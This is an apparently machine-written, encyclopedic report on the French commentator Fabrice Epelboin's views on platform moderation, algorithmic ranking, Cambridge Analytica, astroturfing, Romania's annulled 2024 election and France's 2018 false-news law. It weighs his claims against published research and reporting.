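# Fabrice Epelboin on platform power, algorithmic manipulation and information warfare

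## Fabrice Epelboin's career and the record of his views

Fabrice Epelboin is a French internet entrepreneur, former journalist and teacher at Sciences Po, the Paris university of political and social science. He comments in the French media on the political effects of social-media platforms, including how they rank and remove posts, how campaigns and governments use them to sway opinion, and how much power they give their American owners. He came to these questions through the web industry and activism, and his earlier writing deals more with governments than platforms.

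### Web agencies and ReadWriteWeb

The most detailed account of his early career is *Fabrice Epelboin*, a speaker page from the Open World Forum, a Paris conference on open-source software. He started as an editor in the 1990s, helped make one of the first French CD-ROMs and began working on the internet in 1994. He was a strategic planner at the web agency Babel@stal, where he worked on sites for online business, trading and banking. In 1999 he joined another agency, Owendo, and helped take it public. He also founded the website Prizzo.com, a consultancy called Yades, and Bixmix, a start-up incubator that had not yet launched publicly when he spoke at the forum. Speakers usually write their own conference biographies, so the description of him as an "important actor" in the Owendo listing is probably his own assessment.

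By January 2010 he was editing the French edition of ReadWriteWeb, a technology news site, and campaigning against the Hadopi law. Under that law, French authorities monitored internet users and punished those they suspected of illegal file-sharing, an approach critics called "three strikes". France pioneered the scheme under President Nicolas Sarkozy. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute later judged the body that ran it largely ineffective at curbing copyright infringement.

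A guest post from that month is an early example of his style. In it, Epelboin (2010) used the "Google tax" to criticise the French state. The tax was a levy on online advertising revenue, proposed by a committee looking for ways to raise digital music sales in France. He noted that the committee's head, Patrick Zelnik, was also the producer of the singer Carla Bruni-Sarkozy, the president's wife. He called the tax "just the tip of the iceberg", one part of a "very frightening story" about the government's handling of the internet in a country that prides itself on having invented modern democracy.

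### Reflets and the surveillance trade

Epelboin next wrote for Reflets, a French investigative site that followed the sale of surveillance equipment to foreign governments. Its main subject was Amesys, a brand of the French computer company Bull. *L'affaire Amesys*, a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), dates the wider scandal to late August 2011, when the *Wall Street Journal* described the company's agreement to supply Libya's intelligence services with a system for monitoring communications.

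Epelboin both reported on this and protested against it. His article *Richard Stallman puts a foot in a surveillance society* recounts a stunt at Bull's offices in Tunis, which he and others planned over a barbecue at a hackerspace in Sidi Bou Said. The next day Stallman, the American founder of the free-software movement, walked into the building dressed as his comic persona, "Saint IGNUcius". Epelboin wrote that Bull could intercept communications across an entire country, and that its customers included Qatar, Gabon, Morocco and France as well as Libya. He added that most journalists lacked the technical knowledge to cover the trade, and that politicians in Tunisia, Morocco and France would not explain why the equipment was there or how they meant to use it on their own populations.

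The *Wall Street Journal* and FIDH also support Reflets' account of the Libyan contract. In this article, the longer list of customers rests on Epelboin's word, and he was writing about an event he had helped to stage.

He went further in an interview with the American news site the Daily Dot. Hopkins, in *France's doubled fiber-optic networks suggest spying in Africa*, quotes him on a pattern that Reflets had noticed: wherever a French firm had sold an Amesys system to a dictatorship, the country also had a fibre-optic cable from Alcatel, another French company. Reflets had detected such systems in places including Libya, Benin, Morocco and Qatar. From this, Epelboin hypothesised that the installations were larger than the buyers needed because they had a "dual usage": the local government could watch its citizens, and French intelligence could copy the traffic as well. Another Reflets writer,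 Kitetoa, similarly argued that the cable to Tripoli had far more capacity than its likely users could fill.

Epelboin called the dual-use idea "our guess", which is a fair description. Spare capacity on a cable might be meant for interception, but a company would also build it if it expected traffic to grow. Hopkins reports some circumstantial support, including a finding by Reflets and other French publications that French military intelligence had helped Amesys install the Libyan system. That finding ties the French state to the sale but does not show that French agencies were reading the traffic afterwards.

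Epelboin also told Hopkins that France has no equivalent of the First or Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. "So technically, these actions are all legal," he said. He was criticizing a lack of legal protections, whereas in the Hadopi campaign he had objected to an existing law.

### Sciences Po, Yogosha and his present roles

OuiShare Fest's speaker profile, *Fabrice Epelboin*, describes his teaching at Sciences Po as covering internet subcultures and the social and political impact of technologies. It also describes him as a former journalist who had recently co-founded Yogosha. Yogosha runs a "bug bounty" platform, where companies pay hackers to find security flaws in their systems before criminals do.

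Epelboin's speaker and author biographies call him a co-founder of Yogosha, but the company does not. Yogosha's *Our Story* says that Yassir Kazar and Kévin Liagre met in 2015 and founded the firm together, and it lists Epelboin neither as a founder nor among the staff. The OuiShare Fest event also took place in 2014, a year before the company dates its own start. The organisers may have updated his profile later, or he may have worked on the project before it became a company and left early. There is no sign that he works there now.

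His post at Sciences Po is also hard to date. In June 2026, Atlantico's author page *Fabrice Epelboin* still described him as a teacher there and as Yogosha's co-founder. This is weak evidence that he still teaches there, because news sites often leave such notes unchanged for years and the same sentence includes the doubtful Yogosha credit. He clearly no longer works for ReadWriteWeb.

### Where he has set out his views

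Atlantico is the largest source by number of texts. The site describes itself as a liberal-conservative general news outlet that explains current events with the help of a network of experts, and it credits Epelboin with 228 articles, which it labels as interviews. An editor chooses the subject and asks the questions, and the expert answers while the story is still news. Epelboin's answers are good evidence of what he thought about an event at the time, but weaker evidence of a settled theory, because he did not choose the topic and had little time or room to set out his premises. The number of interviews on a subject does not show how important he considered it, since twenty interviews about Facebook may only mean that Facebook was in the news twenty times. A claim is better evidence of a settled view if he repeats it years apart, in answer to different questions.

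Theatrum Belli, a French site on military affairs, interviewed Epelboin in *Internet, pouvoir et libertés*. It introduces him as a specialist in the social web who investigates for Reflets, with expertise in how surveillance technologies affect the way countries are governed and in information warfare, the use of information by states or their proxies to weaken or steer an opponent. A themed interview lets him connect subjects that would stay separate in a reply about one day's news, though someone else still chooses the questions.

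He also gives long video interviews. These give him time to build an argument, but speech is looser than writing and nobody checks his figures before he says them. On 26 and 27 January 2025, readers of the Liberaux forum, a French discussion board for classical liberals, recommended one of his appearances to each other. None of them gave its title or outlet. The interview remains unidentified, and the readers' reactions don't establish what he said in it.

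He has written fewer articles of his own. He chose the subjects of the 2010 guest post and the Reflets piece and made his case at his own pace, so they are better evidence of what he cares about. They are also polemics, which he wrote during campaigns he was taking part in. His most recent piece is a chapter on the platforms themselves in a multi-author book from 2025.

### How platforms earn money and rank posts

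A social-media platform is usually free to use and earns money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. It uses the data it collects about users to choose which advertisements each one sees. The longer people stay and the more they react, the more advertising it can sell. No user could read everything that others post, so the platform uses a recommendation algorithm, software that chooses and ranks the posts each user sees. It has a commercial reason to put first whatever will keep that user on the platform.

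In his preface to Wormser's *Facebook* (2018), the philosopher Pierre Lévy describes Facebook's bargain with its users as free communication in exchange for data, which the company resells to advertisers. "Resells" is slightly inaccurate, because advertisers on Facebook ordinarily pay to reach a certain kind of user and do not receive that user's data.

Facebook changed its News Feed ranking in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that the company would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Euronews (2018) reported that comments and shares counted for more after the change, and that content from local groups became more prominent. It connected the change to the growth of the *gilets jaunes*, the French protest movement that began late that year. One of the movement's Facebook groups drew 2.7 million followers. The connection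 is plausible, but a large following alone cannot show how big the movement would have been under the old ranking.

Ranking can also work against a user. A platform can leave an account open and its posts in place while showing them to hardly anyone. Users call this a "shadowban", the first topic in Epelboin's chapter.

### The chapter on the "Twitter Files"

Epelboin wrote the ninth chapter of Chardel and Martin (2025), *Vertigineux réseaux* ("Dizzying networks"), a short collection on what social networks do to societies. The chapter is at most a dozen pages long, and its title translates roughly as "The 'Twitter Files', a conspiracy theory... confirmed by Zuckerberg". It opens with shadowbans, followed by a part headed "Another conspiracy theory. Or not", one on Russia with the mocking English heading "Russian, russian everywhere", and a "provisional" conclusion on Brazil and Europe. The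 title and the "Another conspiracy theory" heading both refer to an idea that people dismissed as a conspiracy theory but that turned out to have some truth in it.

The Twitter Files are internal company documents that journalists began publishing in December 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They concern content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, demote or label posts and to suspend accounts. *What's actually in the Twitter Files* (Capitalisn't, 2023) begins its summary with the first instalment, by the American journalist Matt Taibbi. In Taibbi's account, Twitter built its controls to deal with spam and financial fraud, but outsiders then began asking it to use them for other purposes. His example dates from 24 October 2020, days before the US presidential election, when one Twitter executive sent another a list of five tweets with the words "More to review from the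 Biden team" and received the reply "Handled."

The exchange shows that a political campaign had a channel for sending requests to Twitter's moderators, and that the moderators acted on them. Whether they acted improperly depends on what the tweets contained, which Taibbi did not disclose, although four of the five later turned up in internet archives. Joe Biden was a candidate at the time, so this was a campaign's request, not a government order.

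Techdirt, an American technology blog, argued that Taibbi's reporting on the Twitter Files contained a great many errors, some of which the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan put to him in a half-hour interview. Taibbi treated them as side issues, but Techdirt replied that they were central to the story. Anyone who relies on the files therefore has to separate the documents from the commentary published with them.

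In their introduction, Chardel and Martin summarise Epelboin as arguing that what the Twitter Files had begun to reveal far exceeds in scale what Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, did for Donald Trump. They also treat it as known that the firm influenced the 2016 US election and the Brexit vote, but they write that sentence in their own voice, so it is not safe to attribute the claim to him. The comparison of scale is his, but it needs a measure, and the summary does not include one. A consultancy sends messages to chosen voters, while a platform decides which posts people can see. Twitter's moderators could certainly affect more posts than one consultancy could, but that does not mean they had more influence over how people vote.

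In the book's prologue, *Réseaux et tuyaux*, Denis, Hafsi and colleagues trace the volume to a meeting in Versailles in November 2022. Taibbi's first instalment appeared after that, on 2 December, so the chapter cannot be a record of a talk given at the meeting. It reflects Epelboin's thinking at some point between then and the book's publication in 2025.

### What he took up, and when

| Date | Text or activity | Subject |
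|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Guest post, as editor of ReadWriteWeb's French edition | Hadopi, the "Google tax" and the French state's handling of the internet |
| Probably late 2011 or after | Reflets article on Stallman in Tunis | French surveillance exports and politicians' silence about them |
| Mid-2013 or after | Interview with Hopkins | Surveillance systems, fibre-optic cables and gaps in French law |
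| About 2014–2015 | OuiShare Fest profile | Teaching on the political effects of technology and on internet subcultures |
| 2025 | Chapter in *Vertigineux réseaux* | Content moderation on Twitter, with Russia, Brazil and Europe |

Two of the dates are inferences. The Reflets article mentions the contract between Amesys and Muammar Gaddafi's government, which became widely known in August 2011, and Hopkins mentions PRISM, the American surveillance programme revealed in June 2013.

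Up to about 2013, Epelboin wrote mostly about states that watch their citizens and the companies that equip them, but in 2025 his subject was a platform that determines which citizens others can hear. The shift was probably gradual. Theatrum Belli was already introducing him as a specialist in information warfare while he was still investigating surveillance for Reflets, so the two interests overlapped for a time. These texts don't show exactly when the shift happened, because more than ten years separate the Hopkins interview from the book chapter.

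Epelboin's work has dealt with regulation since the Hadopi campaign, and the state has remained a recurring subject. The Twitter Files interested people largely because they showed politicians and officials asking a private company to act on speech. That is fairly similar to the arrangement he had described at Amesys, where a private company did technical work that governments preferred not to discuss.

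## Targeted advertising, recommendation algorithms and influence operations in elections

A campaign, a platform and a hidden sponsor can each influence voters in a different way. A campaign can buy microtargeted advertising, which sends different political messages to small groups of voters chosen using data about them. The campaign pays for the messages and usually puts its name on them, though voters rarely learn why they were shown a particular advertisement. A platform influences voters through its recommendation algorithm, which affects how many people see a post that someone else wrote. Users know that the platform ranks posts, but outsiders can seldom check which posts it promotes. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change opinion in which the sponsor or the coordination is hidden.

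These methods often overlap, and French politicians tend not to distinguish between them. In August 2026 the MEP Raphaël Glucksmann and the Green leader Marine Tondelier responded to foreign interference in the 2027 presidential race by accusing foreign platforms, according to Boursorama's *Ingérences dans la présidentielle* (2026). Tondelier proposed a ban. But a platform that fails to stop another state's campaign has done something different from one that promotes a candidate itself.

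Epelboin also grouped these techniques together in his fullest dated statement on elections. *Fake, manipulations et réseaux sociaux* (Auproux, 2017) is an interview he gave to the magazine *Les Inrocks* just over two weeks after Donald Trump took office. He described astroturfing, big data, psychometrics (the measurement of personality) and fake news as the spearhead of Trump's campaign, and said that Trump's election rested on them. He also said that people like him had been announcing for years that mass surveillance combined with big data would destroy democracy. He thought that whoever could watch a population in detail could also steer it, which connects the interview to his earlier work on Amesys.

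### Cambridge Analytica and microtargeting

In the interview, Epelboin said that Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, had "married" psychometrics and big data to support Brexit. The claim assumes that the firm could infer personality from data, that it used the results in the campaign, and that the resulting messages changed votes.

The data came from a personality quiz app that Aleksandr Kogan, a scholar at Cambridge University, built for Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it and gave it access to their profiles. The quiz scored them on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and Arildsen (2018), in *What can we learn from the Facebook data scandal?*, puts the total number of users whose data was collected at 87 million.

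The next step was psychographic profiling, inferring personality traits from data such as Facebook likes and tailoring messages to them. Kogan had both likes and test scores for the people who took the quiz, so a model could learn which likes went with which traits, then estimate scores for friends who had not taken it. A campaign could, in principle, use those estimates to send an anxious voter a warning about crime and an outgoing one an invitation to a rally.

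MediaWell's *Week Round-Up* (2018) quotes the *Observer*'s report, based on the former employee Christopher Wylie's account, that Cambridge Analytica used personal information taken without authorisation in early 2014 to profile individual American voters. Facebook suspended the firm in March 2018 but rejected the term "data breach", arguing in a statement reproduced in Coppex's *Cambridge Analytica* (2020) that people had chosen to sign up to the app. But the app also collected data about their friends, who had not signed up. If nobody broke in, then Facebook's own rules for apps had allowed that data to be taken.

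Epelboin gave his interview thirteen months before this became a scandal. He saw the firm as part of a wider development, listing Nix alongside Breitbart News, WikiLeaks and Palantir, the surveillance company co-founded by Peter Thiel. By 2025 he considered the case less important than what platforms do themselves, if Chardel and Martin summarise his chapter correctly. Neither the interview nor their summary deals with whether Facebook's ordinary advertising business made Cambridge Analytica possible, the question that the friends' data raises most directly.

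His account of the firm was close to its own publicity. Grassegger (2016) quotes a press release in which Nix said that its "revolutionary approach" had played an "integral part" in Trump's victory. Nix had an incentive to say this because he was selling a service. Theviot (2018) describes the same incentive in French politics, where data consultants tell parties that they can "predict" how voters will behave, and candidates and activists are inclined to believe them.

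Later evidence has weakened the claim. In March 2017, a month after Epelboin's interview, Confessore and Hakim reported in the *New York Times* that Cambridge Analytica's executives conceded they had never used psychographics, the technique that made the firm famous, in their work for the Trump campaign. In October 2020, after a long investigation, the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, reported to Parliament that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. She also judged that its methods were mostly well-known processes using commonly available technology.

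Kogan himself made modest claims for the model. *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*, an article in The Conversation, reports that he compared it to Netflix's film recommendation system, which finds patterns among people with similar tastes and uses them to infer missing information. He reported that it was about as accurate as ordinary voter targeting by race, age and gender, which campaigns had used for decades.

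Targeting can still make political advertising more persuasive. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) pretested advertisements on American policy issues and used machine learning to choose which one each person should see. When all the advertisements were meant to change the same policy attitude, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternative strategies. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied, and they found no evidence that using more than one personal characteristic improved the results. This last finding counts most against psychographic targeting, which was sold on how detailed its profiles were.

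A large relative gain can also be small in absolute terms, because campaign messages persuade so few people. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own, and their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most of these experiments tested letters, calls and doorstep visits, so they are weaker evidence about online advertising. Campaigns can still use data to find supporters and get them to the polls, which may matter in a close race. But Epelboin made a much stronger claim in 2017, and the case he chose does not support it.

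### What ranking does to feeds and to opinions

Epelboin's own statements are less clear about ranking. In 2017 he said that astroturfers manufacture popularity to make a subject more visible, which assumes that outsiders can manipulate a ranking that rewards popularity. In the 2025 chapter, which opens with shadowbans, the platform itself changes what people see instead. That argument assumes that platforms can do this without telling users, which the Twitter Files support, and that the changes affect what people think.

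Researchers tested the second point during the 2020 US election, when Meta let them alter the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not measurably change. In a parallel experiment on some 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

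Changing Meta's ranking for three months clearly changed what people saw but did not detectably change their beliefs. However, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" algorithm in the comparison was not quite the usual one. The participants had also spent years on algorithmic feeds, and turning the ranking off for three months does not undo whatever they had learned from those feeds or remove the accounts they had been led to follow.

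A later experiment on X addressed this second problem. Bocconi University's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* describes the experiment, which Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya ran in 2023 and published in *Nature*. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine, but those who moved the other way did not shift back.

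The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. In *Oui, les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux influencent durablement nos opinions politiques*, published in *Le Monde*, Zhuravskaya (2026) wrote that X's ranking favours right-wing content and changes which accounts users follow. Those who had begun following conservative activists kept doing so after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. This could also explain Meta's null result, since an experiment that only switches the ranking off would miss such an effect.

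This experiment is the best evidence for the general idea behind Epelboin's chapter, but party identification and hostility towards the other side did not change. It also cannot show an effect on votes, because no federal election took place in 2023.

Ranking can also affect partisan hostility if someone designs it to. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did this without X's cooperation, which suggests that the company itself could do much more.

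X also leaned to the right before Musk bought it. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), who mostly worked at Twitter, compared algorithmic and chronological timelines and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This complicates the conclusion many readers drew from the Twitter Files, that the company held conservatives back. Twitter's moderators could restrict some conservative accounts while its algorithm gave the right as a whole a wider audience.

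Recent French evidence is suggestive but weaker, because nobody assigned users to feeds at random. La Grande Conversation's *Sarah Knafo et Elon Musk* (2026) compared two right-wing candidates for mayor of Paris. In February 2026, videos by Sarah Knafo, from Éric Zemmour's party Reconquête, averaged 202,585 views on X, against 20,984 for Rachida Dati's. Per follower, Knafo still had about eight times as many views. Her team said her videos were more engaging, but the engagement figures contradicted this. Other innocent explanations remain, such as links from outside X or viewers abroad who cannot vote in Paris. The Assemblée nationale has also noted a change in the opinions represented on X since Musk bought it, which could come from the ranking or from left-wing users leaving.

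### Astroturfing and the actors he names

Astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many people, is the subject Epelboin knows best. By 2017 he had been teaching it at Sciences Po for several years. He defined it for Auproux as all the techniques, manual or algorithmic, for simulating the activity of a crowd on a social network. It can begin with a few people who back each other up in a discussion without admitting they know each other, but more often it involves invented identities. He also gave examples that long predate social networks, including Richard Nixon's staff writing to newspapers as ordinary citizens and the forged letters that Cassius sends Brutus in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*.

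Epelboin named three kinds of actor, which were states (China, South Korea, the United States and Britain), brands and political groups. His main commercial example was Samsung, which paid Taiwanese students to complain online about imaginary faults in a rival's phone. But he thought informal political groups could be the most disruptive. In his view, a few hundred people with no central command could pass for a movement, push a subject into the news and then disperse, because journalists still did not understand social networks.

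The concept of astroturfing fits this third group less well. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) defines astroturfing as manipulating authenticity so that organisations' communications appear sincere, and places its online forms on a continuum. A few hundred activists who post together may be sincere, but they deceive people about their number and their coordination. Ordinary campaigners do a little of that whenever they agree on a hashtag. The concept is also hard to apply to Epelboin's own example, the burkini controversy of summer 2016, which he called a fine case of astroturfing that had fooled politicians and the media. Coordinated accounts may well have inflated the controversy, but he offered no evidence in the interview, and mayors did ban the garment.

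His list omits Russia, although he mentions the role of hackers and WikiLeaks in the American campaign. He does not use the term "information warfare" in the interview either. The term implies an opponent, so it would hardly fit his two most detailed state examples, China's official commentators and South Korea's secret service, which both tried to influence their own citizens. Eight years later he gave the Russia section of his chapter a mocking title. He seems to have worried more consistently about governments and factions manipulating the public at home than about attacks from Russia.

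South Korea is another case where proof that an operation took place can easily be taken as proof of its effect. Epelboin said that the country's secret service had "heavily influenced" public opinion before the 2012 presidential election by smearing the opposition candidate from a network of fake Twitter accounts. South Korean courts later convicted the agency's former director over the operation, but the convictions did not establish how many voters changed their minds.

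Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, measured Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter directly. They linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts each could have seen from accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American personas. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study did not cover Facebook or the hacked Democratic emails, which reached far more people through the press.

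The press is where Epelboin's argument is strongest, I would say for anyone who reads the interview closely.

An essay from the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a French think tank, similarly concludes that in 2016 Russia exploited existing weaknesses, including the bad habits of round-the-clock news. Fake accounts that few voters see can still matter if an editor mistakes their posts for public opinion.

### His forecasts for France

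Epelboin told Auproux that nothing serious had yet happened in the 2017 French campaign. He expected any serious incident to come in the last weeks, as in South Korea, and doubted it would have a significant impact. He was right on both counts. Two days before the run-off in May, unknown people published thousands of emails stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, and Macron won with 66% of the vote. Epelboin's workshop at Sciences Po that year covered how someone might disrupt the election with a WikiLeaks-style strategy.

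His longer-term forecasts were less accurate. He said that the 2022 election would follow the model of Trump's campaign, and recalled warning that these developments would "inexorably" bring Le Pen to the presidency. Such methods did appear in 2022. Chomel, Panahi and Chavalarias searched more than 150 million interactions on French Twitter for coordinated behaviour by parties, and report in *Manipulation During the French Presidential Campaign* that the extreme parties of left and right had a distinctive internal structure. ISD's *Amplification de voix* (2022) cites several investigations into suspicious online tactics by Zemmour's team, including astroturfing.

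Zemmour took 7% in the first round, and his party won no seats in the legislative elections. ISD describes this as a deep gap between his visibility and his real support. Le Pen reached the run-off and lost again. Visibility may have helped Zemmour put his issues on the agenda, but it did not make him a serious contender.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election seems at first to show the opposite. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider with no party, had been polling in single digits before the vote. He campaigned almost entirely on social media and won the first round on 24 November with 23%, four points ahead of the centrist Elena Lasconi, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

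The evidence of coordination is fairly strong. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) describes paid political content that passed through networks of influencers without proper disclosure, and reports more than 100 million views of Georgescu's content in two months. Romania has about 19 million people, so many must have watched repeatedly, or part of the audience was foreign or fake.

It is less clear who was behind it. The authorities alleged cyberattacks and a Russian-style TikTok campaign in intelligence reports that the president declassified, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. Resemblance to earlier Russian operations is grounds for suspicion but does not identify a sponsor. The Romanian investigative site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, a governing party, had paid for an influencer campaign that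 ended up promoting Georgescu. At least some of the hidden money was therefore domestic, which fits Epelboin's list of actors better than a purely Russian explanation does.

BROD says only that someone "seemed" to have systematically exploited TikTok's ranking algorithm. Georgescu was more visible than his rivals, but paid influencers, fake accounts and real enthusiasm could all produce that without TikTok deciding to favour him. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, points out that neither the court's decision nor the secret service's report examined how the operation affected the algorithm or the voting.

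The court based the annulment on "irregularities and electoral law violations" that had compromised the equality of candidates and the transparency of the campaign, including its financing. A candidate can break those rules without gaining votes, so the court did not need to show that the online campaign had won any. The jump from single digits in the polls to 23% of the vote makes it plausible that the online campaign had some effect, but polls can also miss late decisions and voters who dislike the established parties.

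Georgescu's support kept growing after the annulment. IRIS (2025), a French institute for international affairs, reports that he was polling above 45% by early March 2025, when he was famous and could present himself as the victim of what he called a coup. The authorities barred him from the May rerun. Another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with 41% but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

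## False-news laws, the power of US platforms and European digital sovereignty

States, platforms and technology suppliers can all stop a message from circulating, but in different ways. A state can make a claim unlawful and have a judge order its removal. A platform applies its own rules, and can delete a post or suspend its author without involving a court. The firms that own servers and app stores rarely look at individual posts, but they can withdraw a service their customers depend on, by choice or because their home government orders it.

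Epelboin has dealt with the power of the state in the Hadopi campaign, of the platform in his 2025 chapter on Twitter, and of the supplier in his guess that France could read traffic through the systems Amesys sold abroad. In all three cases he suspected governments and private interests of secretly working together. This suspicion is the closest his dated texts come to a general answer, although he did not present it as one.

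No dated statements by Epelboin have been found on France's 2018 false-news law, the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or Europe's dependence on American technology. He has probably discussed some of these topics, given how often Atlantico has interviewed him, and he still speaks about the general subject. AgoraVox's *Les nouveaux visages de la censure avec Fabrice Epelboin* (2026), posted on 28 November, presents a video programme on the "new faces of censorship" with him as the main guest. The promoter, rather than Epelboin, warns in the accompanying text of a growing threat to free expression.

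### France's law against the manipulation of information

President Macron announced the law on 3 January 2018, eight months after the theft of his campaign's emails. *Fake news et triche électorale en ligne* (2018), a note from that month by the think tank Terra Nova, lists the abuses behind the announcement, including online smear campaigns, fake accounts that spread rumours and the constant risk of hacking. In March the government gave MPs from Macron's party a working document as the basis for a bill. Ben Nimmo, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, told Institut Montaigne in *Macron's Plan Against Fake News. 3 Questions to Ben Nimmo* (2018) that a law could be one tool among several.

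The emergency procedure is available only for presidential, parliamentary and European elections and national referendums, starting three months before the first day of the month of the vote. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with a legal interest can apply to a court in Paris, which has 48 hours to rule. The judge can order a host or an internet provider to stop the spread of a factual claim. To do so, the judge must find that the claim is inaccurate or misleading, that it could distort the vote, and that someone is spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means such as bots.

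The Constitutional Council narrowed the test further before the law took effect. Both the falsehood and the risk to the vote must be obvious, and the law does not cover opinions, parodies or mere exaggerations.

During the same period, large platforms must tell users who has paid to promote content on matters of public debate and, above a set threshold, how much they paid. A breach carries up to a year in prison under the Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018). Because this requirement concerns payments, enforcing it doesn't involve judging whether a claim is true.

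The bill's supporters said it was narrower than its critics feared. One speaker told an Assemblée nationale committee that it was aimed only at disinformation, meaning falsehoods produced deliberately to harm a person, an organisation or a country. The speaker also warned that "deepfakes", or convincing fabricated recordings, would soon make the problem worse.

France could already punish some false news under its press law of 1881 and its electoral code. But in its *Avis sur les propositions de loi* (2018), the Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on draft laws, accepted that these rules did not necessarily cover well-funded campaigns, some of them foreign. It said platforms amplified such campaigns because controversy and paid promotion suited their business.

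It had serious doubts about the remedy, however. A judge would have two days to decide what was false, perhaps without hearing from the author, and at a time when French and European case law requires more tolerance of exaggeration than usual. The applicant would have to prove a negative. If a newspaper reports that a candidate has a secret offshore account, for instance, the candidate can hardly prove that it does not exist. The ruling might also come too late, or revive a rumour that people were beginning to forget. And a test limited to artificial spread would miss false claims passed on by ordinary users.

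The Conseil d'État still judged the procedure proportionate, because it covered only deliberate attempts to distort a vote. A candidate would also gain a quick court decision to cite in reply. This benefit is fairly modest and depends on voters trusting the judge more than the rumour. Parliament adopted several of the Conseil's suggestions, including the three-month limit and the requirement that false news be spread deliberately.

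The Senate opposed the bill. A Senate report reviewed the laws already in force and described a French legal tradition of free criticism and polemic in politics, which the European Court of Human Rights supports. An opponent of the bill recalled in the Assemblée nationale that two Senate committees had moved to reject it outright, and added that Julian King, then a European commissioner, had raised the risk that ill-timed laws would lead to censorship. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à la lutte contre la manipulation de l'information* (2018) records that the Senate rejected the text again at its second reading. The lower house, which has the last word under the French constitution, passed the bill that November.

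The first notable case came in May 2019, before the European elections. Christophe Castaner, the interior minister, had tweeted that protesters had "attacked" a Paris hospital, but videos suggested that many of them had gone in to escape tear gas. Two Communist politicians asked the court to order Twitter to remove the tweet. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (Morin-Desailly, 2018) lists one of them, Pierre Ouzoulias, as a vice-president of the Senate culture committee. The judge refused the request because the minister had exaggerated a real event and nobody had shown that bots or other artificial means had spread the tweet.

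The ruling eased the fear that judges would remove political speech lightly, but it also showed how limited the procedure is. The procedure covers only part of the threat Epelboin described in 2017. A network of invented identities could meet the test of artificial spread, but a few hundred real activists who coordinate their posts and then disperse might not. Once journalists have reported the activists' story, an order against the original posts achieves little.

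He overstated the point when he told Hopkins that France has no equivalent of the First Amendment. The Conseil d'État tested the bill against Article 11 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, both of which protect free expression. Unlike the First Amendment, both texts expressly let the law set limits, so French courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, whereas American courts would strike down many such restrictions outright.

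### Trump's suspension and who leans on the moderators

On 6 January 2021, while Trump's supporters were attacking the US Capitol, Twitter locked his account and required the removal of three of his tweets (Ortutay, 2021, *Twitter freezes Trump's account as social media platforms silence his remarks*). Facebook blocked him for 24 hours, then extended the block to at least two weeks and possibly indefinitely (Clayton, Kelion and Molloy, 2021, *Facebook blocks Trump 'until transition complete'*). On 8 January Twitter banned him permanently, citing "the risk of further incitement of violence" (Clark, 2021, *Twitter Permanently Suspends President Trump's Account*).

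Several European leaders who had no sympathy for Trump still objected to the ban. Angela Merkel's spokesman called it "problematic" because she thought legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, similarly criticised a "digital oligarchy" for regulating itself. The argument for the ban was that violence was under way, Trump was the most powerful man in the country, and no public authority was likely to act in time.

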